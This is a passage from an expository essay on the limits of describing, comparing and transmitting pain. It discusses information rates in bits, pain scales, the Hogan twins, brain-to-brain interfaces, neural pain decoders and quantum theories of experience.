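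| Everything again each minute | 7,800 | 3.4 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Everything again each second | 470,000 | 3.4 hours | 13 hours |
| Knight's whole moment | 200,000 | 1.4 hours | 5.6 hours |

At the higher rate, the woman could just manage to describe her whole headache every second as it happened, but at the lower rate she would still be talking long after it had gone. A single description takes a few seconds at either rate, though, so the slowness of speech can't be why she struggles to answer the doctor.

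The McGill form is a better guide to how long describing a pain takes in practice. Boyle and colleagues say that patients need 15 to 20 minutes to complete it the first time. Even if their answers carried the full 45 bits, that would be about a twentieth of a bit per second. Patients spend some of that time on instructions and other questions, and must spend much of the rest choosing between words such as "boring" and "drilling", which takes far longer than saying the chosen word.

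Choosing words may also interfere with memory. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which people watched a video of a crime, and those who then described the culprit's face were later worse at picking the culprit out of a line-up. When 31 laboratories repeated the experiment and had people describe the face straight after the video, correct identifications fell by only 4 percentage points. When people waited 20 minutes before describing it, 22 laboratories found a drop of 16 points. Researchers have reported a similar effect for colours. If pain works the same way, writing a careful description of Tuesday's throb could make it harder for the woman to recognise the same throb next month.

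The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whose comment Xie and Alanwar report, object that the figure of 10 bits a second leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which occupies much of the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher" rate. However, he accepted the argument for conscious tasks, and describing a headache is a conscious task.

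The way Zheng and Meister count also makes their figure hard to apply to sensations. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder adds nothing, because the same letter appears. By that rule, the woman's groans and tone of voice don't count if the task is to fill in a form, although her husband may learn a good deal from them. The figure of 39 bits a second for speech leaves them out too.

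A limit on what people do with a sensation does not establish how much of it they feel. Zheng and Meister think it does for vision, and they call the impression of seeing detail everywhere an illusion. But Block could accept all their measurements and still hold that Sperling's participants experienced more letters than they could report.

### When two people say "7"

Finer steps wouldn't make the 33-bit description reliable for comparing two people's headaches. "Step 14 of 21" is a position between a person's own faintest and strongest pain, and another person's scale may begin and end somewhere else. Most doctors use a simpler scale from 0 to 10, which has the same problem.

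Suppose everyone rates pain as a share of the worst they have ever felt, which counts as 10. On some scale that nobody can observe, the woman's headache has a strength of 35 and her worst pain had a strength of 50, so she says "7". A man whose worst pain had a strength of 100 would rate the same headache 3.5, and when he says "7", his pain has a strength of 70. A doctor who hears "7" from both can't tell whether their pains are equal.

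*Measures of Adult Pain* notes that the top of a common pain scale may be labelled "worst imaginable pain" or "pain as bad as it could be", and that the phrases have varied widely. People's answers also cluster around favourite numbers if the scale displays them. *Metric Anatomy of Pain* gives the smallest change that matters to patients on a 0 to 10 scale as 2 points, or 30 per cent. It also reports close agreement (0.86, where 1 is perfect) between this scale and one on which patients mark a point on a line. The agreement suggests that people answer consistently, but someone with an unusual idea of the worst pain will use that idea on both scales.

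A survey of 1,604 people with cluster headache avoids part of the problem, because each person rated several pains. *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*, by the research group QRI, reports the average ratings that Burish and colleagues published in 2021. Respondents rated cluster headache 9.7 out of 10. Those who had been through labour rated it 7.2, and those who had had kidney stones rated them 6.9. Gunshot wounds were rated 6.0 by 25 people, and migraine 5.4 by 663. Since the same people rated both cluster headache and migraine, the gap between the two can't come from one group being more stoical.

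The survey has other limits. Patient Care Online's *Cluster headache pain and symptomatology* describes it as an internet questionnaire that people filled in themselves. Those with the worst attacks may have been the most likely to take part, and many were rating pains from years before. Because they had all had cluster headaches, they also weren't typical judges of labour or migraine. A mother might rate labour a 10, then lower it to a 7 after her first cluster headache, even if she remembers the pain the same way. Researchers could look for this shift by collecting ratings before and after people develop the condition.

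At the top of the scale, the ratings hardly distinguish one patient from another. Seventy-two per cent of respondents rated cluster headache 10. If everyone answered in whole numbers, an average of 9.7 limits the entropy of the answers to about 1 bit, although eleven possible answers could carry up to 3.5. Some of those who said "10" may have had far worse attacks than others.

QRI suspects that this happens on a large scale. Its "heavy-tailed valence" hypothesis is that human pleasures and pains range over at least two orders of magnitude, so the worst pain could be hundreds of times as intense as a mild one. Part of the support comes from a survey of only 77 people, and it isn't clear what it means to call one pain a hundred times as intense as another. The hypothesis needn't change the number of bits, though, because they record only which level the woman has reached, not how far apart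 the levels are. Twenty-one levels can cover a hundredfold range if each is about 26 per cent stronger than the last, and they still take 4.4 bits.

Words raise the same difficulty as numbers. Xie and Alanwar discuss a study that found, among 100 people, between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts for an ordinary noun such as "penguin". Each person assumed that the others shared their concept. People are unlikely to agree more on what "throbbing" means, because they can't observe the sensation together as they can a penguin.

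One remedy is to compare the pain with something outside the scale. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk asked people to match the strength of a bitter chemical to the loudness of a sound. The most sensitive tasters chose much louder sounds than the rest, a difference that ordinary rating scales could hide. If the woman matched her throb to a shout, and another patient who also said "7" matched his to a whisper, her pain would probably be the stronger. This assumes that a shout sounds about equally loud to both of them, which is reasonable for averages of large groups but risky for two individuals, especially during a migraine, when ordinary noise can be hard to bear.

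## Passing on or recording a sensation without words

Matching a throb to a shout relies on each patient's judgement of how loud the shout is. A direct connection between two brains might seem to avoid such judgements, because the doctor could feel the headache. Dennett considered such a device for vision, which he called the Brainstorm machine after a film. It fits on one person's head and feeds that person's visual experience into another's brain. The receiver closes his eyes and accurately reports everything the sender is looking at, except that he marvels at the yellow sky and the red grass.

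The receiver might conclude that he and the other person see colours differently. Then a technician reinserts the plug upside down, and the receiver reports a blue sky and green grass. Dennett asks which way up the plug should go. The machine's builders could only decide by adjusting it until the two people's reports agreed, and they already had those reports before they built it. Dennett concludes that nobody could compare two people's qualia even with perfect technology.

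The plug has fewer plausible positions than the story suggests. Palmer's work on the inverted spectrum implies that swapping blue and yellow would change which colours look alike unless black and white were swapped too. The builders could rule out many positions by checking whether the sender and the receiver agreed about which colours were alike. If the similarities between possible headaches are asymmetrical enough, the same check might leave only one position for a plug that carried pain. A structuralist would then say the machine was correctly adjusted, but anyone who thinks a quale is more than its relations to other qualia would still ask whether the doctor's throb felt like the woman's.

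Dennett applies the same reasoning to a single person. In his example, a woman wakes up to find that grass looks red. A surgeon might have altered the pathways from her eyes, or the links to her memories of how grass used to look. She would be equally astonished either way, so her astonishment doesn't reveal which change the surgeon made. On this view, memory is like a cable from an earlier self, and she relies on it whenever she compares today's headache with an earlier one. But the mere possibility of tampering is a weak reason to distrust her comparison, and she has no evidence that anyone has tampered with her memory.

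### A bridge of neurons

Ramachandran and Hirstein, in *Three Laws of Qualia* (1997), are more hopeful, because they think the barrier between minds comes from translation. They imagine a scientist much like Mary, except that her eyes can't distinguish colours, though her brain could process them. She shows a man a complete diagram of what happens in his brain when he sees red, and he asks where the red is. They believe he can't tell her what red is like because the experience is lost when he turns nerve impulses into English. They propose that she run a cable of living neurons from his V4, a brain area that processes colour, to the same area in her brain. They suggest she might then see what he means by red.

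She might well see something, but largely because her own colour areas are assumed to be intact. The impulses would activate those areas, and a surgeon with a good enough electrode might do the same without involving the man at all. She would learn what a colour looks like when her brain produces it, which is more than Mary could learn from any book. But this would be no better than the Brainstorm machine as evidence about the man, since somebody has to decide which fibre of the cable goes where.

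They also discuss an intelligent fish that senses electric fields. A human brain has no area for this, so a cable would have nothing to connect to. They suggest grafting the relevant part of the fish's brain, along with its connections, onto a person's. The graft would transfer the tissue that produces the sensation, not just a signal from it.

In *Mindmelding*, Hirstein (2008) develops a version for two people. He places conscious representations of what a person sees, hears and feels mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. The processes that attend to those representations and use them to make decisions are mostly in the prefrontal lobes, and thick bundles of fibres connect the two regions. In his experiment, surgeons would cut the doctor's bundles and connect his prefrontal lobes to the back of the woman's brain. If it worked, the two would share one set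 of representations, rather than the doctor receiving a copy of her headache. Hirstein thinks a doctor could hear the ringing in a patient's ears this way, instead of relying on the patient's description.

He imagines a receiver announcing that what the sender calls "red" is green. To say this, the receiver must compare the sender's colour with his own memories of green, which he formed through the bundles the surgeons have since cut. His verdict therefore depends on how the surgeons matched the new fibres to the old ones. Hirstein would match them by position, and he expects the two brains to need a "tuning period". If the tuning went well, the receiver might soon call the colour red like everybody else, and nobody could tell whether he had discovered an error or got used to a difference.

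A cable into the doctor's pain areas would give him his own sensation, shaped by his own brain. Hirstein's surgery might instead give him the woman's sensation, though his brain would still shape how he interpreted it. This assumes that the back of the brain determines how a headache feels. If the prefrontal lobes contribute to the feeling, the two would share only part of it. Hirstein accepts that nobody could have the whole of another person's conscious state, because that would be "me becoming you" and not one person knowing another. *When Two Become One* uses the term "mind merger" for distinct minds combining into one. After a complete merger, the doctor would no longer be a separate person who could learn how the patient felt.

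### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Nobody has performed Hirstein's surgery, but a connection between two brains may have grown naturally in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in October 2006 and joined at the head. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) reports that scans show a thin line between their brains. The twins' neurosurgeon calls it a thalamic bridge because he believes it links one girl's thalamus, a relay for most of the senses, to her sister's. Several other neuroscientists who saw a single image hesitated to confirm the exact anatomy, though many thought the line probably carried signals.

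The best physical evidence comes from a test done when the girls were two. The neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. Krista's electrodes picked up a strong response from the back of the brain, which processes vision. The test also worked with the twins' roles reversed. He didn't publish the results, and scalp electrodes are poor at locating activity, but most neuroscientists would take any response in the other twin as a sign of some connection.

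Nearly all other information about the twins comes from their family, journalists and television. In *A case of shared consciousness*, the philosopher Cochrane (2020) regretted that no scientist had published a thorough first-hand report on them. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2025), the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that the parents keep researchers away.

Dominus spent five days with the girls when they were four. She tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista couldn't see it, and Krista said, "Now do me." On other occasions one girl named a toy that only her sister could see, or pointed to the spot where someone was touching her sister. They also sometimes guessed wrong. When their neurologist gave Tatiana a stuffed turkey and asked Krista what it was, Krista said "Robin?", which the neurologist thought remarkably close. David Carmel, a cognitive neuroscientist, pointed out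 that a girl might pick up clues by feeling tiny movements of her sister's head. Accounts also differ about which girl likes ketchup. In Dominus's article Krista likes it and Tatiana scrapes the taste off her own tongue, whereas in the documentary that Cochrane cites, Tatiana likes it and Krista tries to stop her eating it. The girls' tastes may have changed, or somebody may have mixed up the names.

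A 2017 documentary shows the twins with a headache. Krista says, "my sister has a headache", and immediately both girls howl at the same moment. An interviewer later asks which of them gets the headaches, and Tatiana answers, "both of us, it's like… big", spreading her arms. The documentary also covers a sledging accident in which Tatiana landed on her bottom. Both girls cried, but Krista said afterwards that she had felt it and that it hadn't hurt her.

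Cochrane considers three ways to understand such episodes. The twins might share a single consciousness, which he thinks unlikely, partly because each seems to control some movements that the other can't. They might be two people who share some experiences, so that one headache belongs to both. Or each might have her own headache, because signals cross the bridge and produce a second one. He argues that no practical test could distinguish a shared headache from two matching ones, because copying could explain any agreement between the girls' reports, however close. In principle, a researcher could try to change how the pain felt to one girl without changing how it felt to the other, but nobody has that much control over a brain.

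He nevertheless thinks it likely that the twins share some pains. In his view, the brain has no central place where everything becomes conscious, so each aspect of an experience is conscious where the brain processes it. Some processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before it. When Krista hurts her arm, her own nerves and thalamus complete those stages before anything reaches Tatiana, whose brain doesn't need to repeat them. The aspects of the pain that depend on those stages would then be one and the same for both girls. Later stages, such as working out where the pain is, could differ. The sledging accident would fit this account if both girls felt the sensation but only Tatiana found it unpleasant. It would also fit if Krista felt a faint copy of Tatiana's pain.

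Hirstein reached a different conclusion about sight. In the Oxford University Press blog post *Mindmelding*, he says that signals from one girl's eyes seem to split so early that the twins end up with two similar experiences. He and Cochrane could both be right, since the brain does most of its visual processing after the thalamus, which is why Cochrane chose pain.

The weak point in Cochrane's argument is the claim that activity in the thalamus can be part of a conscious pain. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that perceptions become conscious only at later stages, when they are available to working memory, and the twins have separate machinery for those stages. Cochrane replies that the process that makes a pain conscious may occur in one place and the pain in another. This reply shows how Prinz's theory could allow a shared pain, but it is not a strong reason to think the twins have one.

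Cochrane does propose a good test of a related claim. The twins say that they talk to each other in their heads. Researchers could ask them to agree silently on a number from one to a thousand and then say it aloud together. Each success would be evidence that nearly 10 bits of information had passed between them, far more than small head movements could easily carry. This would show that they can communicate, but it wouldn't show that they feel the same thing. The best description Tatiana could give of the headache was "big", although she may be one of only two people who have ever felt somebody else's.

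### What brain-to-brain interfaces send

Engineers have connected people's brains without surgery. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) reports the first demonstration, from 2013. One person imagined moving a hand during a computer game, electrodes on the scalp detected this, and a magnetic pulse to a second person's motor cortex made that person's hand move. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) describes sending short greetings as strings of 0s and 1s. The receiver got about 2 bits a minute, so the 33-bit description of the headache would take about a quarter of an hour.

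For Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, five groups of three people played a game like Tetris. Two senders could see the whole screen. The receiver couldn't see the gap at the bottom and had to decide whether to turn the falling block. The message travelled like this:

1. A sender who wanted the block turned looked at a light flashing 17 times a second. A sender who didn't looked at one flashing 15 times a second.
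2. Scalp electrodes picked up the matching rhythm in the sender's brain, and a computer read it as "yes" or "no".
3. For "yes", a magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head produced a phosphene, a brief flash of light that nobody else could see. For "no", the pulse produced no flash.
4. The receiver chose by looking at one of two flashing lights, and the senders then had a chance to correct the choice.

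On average the groups got 13 of the 16 blocks right. The mutual information between the receiver and the more reliable sender was 0.336 bits per decision, compared with 1 bit for a perfect link. The computer was programmed to garble the other sender's answers in ten of the sixteen rounds, and the figure for that sender was 0.051 bits. Small samples inflate such figures, and Jiang and colleagues estimate the bias at 0.045 bits, so the second sender may have conveyed almost nothing. Even with ideal coding, sending the headache's 33 bits at the higher rate would take about a hundred decisions.

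No sender in these experiments passed on a sensation. The BrainNet sender saw a flickering light and a block, while the receiver saw a flash that meant "yes" only because the players had agreed that it would. A tap on the shoulder could have conveyed the same answer. *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, on an earlier version of the interface, mentions that phosphenes are private to the receiver. Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans* describes the message between the players as a yes-or-no instruction. Faster interfaces of this type would let the woman send her description without speaking, but she would still have to encode it, and her friend would still have to know the code.

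### Reading pain from the brain

Recording a headache requires only one brain. Tor Wager and his colleagues published the best-known attempt to read pain from brain scans in 2013. They applied heat ranging from harmless to clearly painful to the arms of 20 volunteers, who rated it while a scanner measured blood flow throughout the brain. A program then gave each small region a weight so that the weighted sum of the activity predicted the ratings as well as possible. The researchers called this set of weights a neurologic signature of pain. Applying it to a new scan produces a single number.

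The signature distinguished painful heat from warmth, from waiting for pain and from remembering it, with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 94 per cent. In 33 new people, it separated pain from warmth with 93 per cent accuracy. In a third group of 40 people who had recently gone through a painful break-up, it responded much more to heat than to photographs of their former partners. In a fourth group of 21, its response fell when they received remifentanil, a strong painkiller.

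These results are impressive for a choice between two options. If pain and warmth are equally likely, a classification that is right 93 per cent of the time carries about 0.63 bits of information. The signature also tracks the strength of heat pain, but it was not designed to distinguish a throb from a sting.

The signature also misses some changes in reported pain. Choong-Wan Woo and his colleagues found in 2015 that volunteers could raise or lower their pain ratings by thinking of the heat as damaging or as pleasant, but the signature hardly changed. When Matthias Zunhammer and his colleagues pooled 20 placebo studies in 2018, they found that placebos clearly reduced people's ratings but barely affected the signature. The scans alone can't show whether the volunteers' pain changed in ways that the signature doesn't measure, or whether they felt much the same pain and rated it differently.

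Activity in brain regions associated with pain doesn't always mean that a person is in pain either. In 2016 Tim Salomons and his colleagues scanned two people born without the ability to feel pain. Pressure that would normally hurt activated much the same regions in them as in other people. The study didn't test Wager's signature, which uses a finer pattern of activity.

Pain that comes and goes over months is harder to study in a scanner than brief pain. In 2023, Prasad Shirvalkar and his colleagues reported on four patients with severe chronic pain, three with pain after a stroke and one with pain in a missing limb. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in two regions at the front of the brain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex. Several times a day, for months, the patients rated their pain at home and made a short recording of their brain activity. Programs trained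 separately on each patient could then distinguish worse pain from milder pain. The orbitofrontal cortex was more useful for this, whereas brief heat pain involved the anterior cingulate more. Four patients are too few to show how widely these patterns hold, and a program trained on one person isn't expected to work on another.

In 2025, Yuhao Huang and his colleagues studied something closer to ordinary pain in twelve people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains and were staying in hospital under continuous video. The patients reported whatever pain they happened to have. Programs could use activity across many brain regions to tell each person's states of high and low pain apart, and the pattern stayed stable for hours. Facial expressions alone also gave useful predictions, so the woman's husband, who watches her face, has some of the same evidence.

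All these programs learn from what people report, so one trained on the woman's ratings would use her scale, whatever she counts as a 10. If she randomly rates the same pain a 6 on some days and an 8 on others, the program can average out these errors over hundreds of examples and give steadier ratings than she does. But it can't average out a habit that affects every rating. If she and a male patient both say "7" but his brain shows twice as much activity, his pain may be stronger, or his brain may use more activity for the same pain, and Dennett's technician would face the same uncertainty with the plug.

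Quality is harder still, because to train a program to recognise exactly how Tuesday's throb was duller, researchers would need a label for the difference, and the woman has none. A computer could search her recordings for differences she never mentioned, and would surely find some, but the recordings would not show which of them she had felt. If researchers pointed one out, she might recognise it ("yes, it was like that when the pain spread"). A recording could therefore help her describe the pain better, but the evidence that she had felt the difference would still be her word.

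### Replaying a whole brain

A complete recording would not need labels, because its purpose would be to bring the headache back. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) ask whether replaying brain activity could bring back an experience. They imagine recording every electrical impulse in every neuron while a woman looks at a green light and presses a button to show that she sees it, then making each neuron fire again at exactly the same times. Biologists have done this on a tiny scale, replaying a recorded impulse into one squid cell and getting practically the same response in the next cell. The largest array that Gidon and colleagues mention has 65,536 channels, about one for every 1.3 million neurons in a human brain. Recording whether each neuron fired in each millisecond would produce about 86 trillion bits a second before compression.

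During the replay the woman presses the button again. This isn't evidence that she sees green, because the equipment also controls the neurons that move her finger. Gidon and colleagues then ask what would happen if someone blocked every connection between her neurons. The firing wouldn't change, because the equipment already controls when each neuron fires. It also wouldn't change if surgeons moved her visual cortex to a dish and replayed its firing there, or eventually scattered all her neurons. If firing is enough for experience, the scattered cells see green. Readers who find this absurd have to explain what else experience needs and at which step it was lost.

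According to integrated information theory, an experience consists of causes and effects within the brain, so it would disappear at the first step, when the neurons stop affecting one another. On that view, the recording could describe the woman's headache in enormous detail, but replaying it would produce her groans without her pain. The equipment could avoid this problem by putting her brain into the state it was in at two o'clock on Tuesday and then letting it run by itself. But this would work only on her own brain, because nobody else has the same neurons with the same connections. Before replaying her headache in the doctor, someone would have to decide which of his cells should stand in for which of hers.

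### Could an experience be quantum information?

Georgiev (2020), in *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information*, argues that no recording could be complete, because the laws of physics forbid it. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, and anyone can read it and copy it. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in a combination of the two:

|ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1

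A qubit's state can be written as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the corresponding state. Nobody can then recover the original α and β. Writing them down exactly could take infinitely many digits, but the measurement yields only one bit. Holevo's theorem implies that measuring *n* qubits can yield at most *n* bits. The no-cloning theorem rules out any machine that perfectly copies unknown quantum states.

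Georgiev identifies a person's experience with the quantum state of the brain. In his view, a patient can tell a doctor only as much about a sensation as Holevo's limit allows, which caps the classical information that can be extracted from a quantum state, and the rest stays private. He thinks this explains how people can say meaningful things about their sensations without being able to say everything, a possibility he thinks Wittgenstein missed in his beetle argument.

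The limit is too high to explain why she has trouble saying how the throb is duller. Thirty-three qubits could supply all 33 bits of the estimate for her headache, and a single cell contains trillions of atoms, so she isn't short of qubits.

The theorem also restricts what someone can learn by measuring an *unknown* state. A physicist who has prepared a qubit knows α and β, can write them down to as many digits as a colleague wants, and can tell the colleague how to prepare another. So a state that can't be read by measurement can sometimes still be described. If the woman knows her sensation simply by having it, Georgiev needs to explain why she can't describe it as the physicist can describe the qubit. Physicists can also use quantum teleportation to move an unknown state from one particle to another without reading it. This destroys the original state and uses two ordinary bits and a pair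 of linked particles for each qubit. If Georgiev were right about experience, it might in principle be possible to transfer a headache even though nobody could record it.

He rejects ordinary physical accounts because, if Mary's memory of red were made of ordinary bits, somebody could have printed them in her books. Somebody could have, but a description of a memory doesn't supply the memory, as with de Léon's pineapple. He makes a similar distinction in his own account of memory, where he says that people store ordinary records which lead their brains back into states like the earlier ones, and that the same records wouldn't work in a brain that had never had the experience. The quantum theorems don't imply that the records would fail in such a brain.

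Every stone has a quantum state that nobody can fully read, so this doesn't distinguish minds from other things. Georgiev accepts that and attributes some elementary form of experience to all particles. To explain why a person has one mind and not trillions, he restricts unified minds to "pure" states in which the parts of the brain are entangled, meaning that no part has a complete state of its own.

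Many physicists doubt that a brain could sustain such states, because it is warm and wet and its particles constantly collide. Each collision entangles the particles with their surroundings, so they no longer have a pure state of their own. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that this would destroy the relevant quantum states in neurons within 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas anything resembling thought takes the brain at least a thousandth of a second. Supporters of a rival quantum theory redid the calculation for the protein tubes inside cells and got times of up to about 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still far shorter than one throb. Tegmark's estimate depends on which particles carry the state, so it doesn't refute every quantum theory of mind, but Georgiev's theory requires entanglement across whatever part of the brain has the experience.

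Quantum laws offer little protection against the pain decoders, although Georgiev hopes these laws will at least protect people from mind-reading machines. The decoders use blood flow and the combined electrical activity of many neurons. Anyone can measure these signals repeatedly and copy the results, and Holevo's theorem would not stop a better decoder from extracting all 33 bits.
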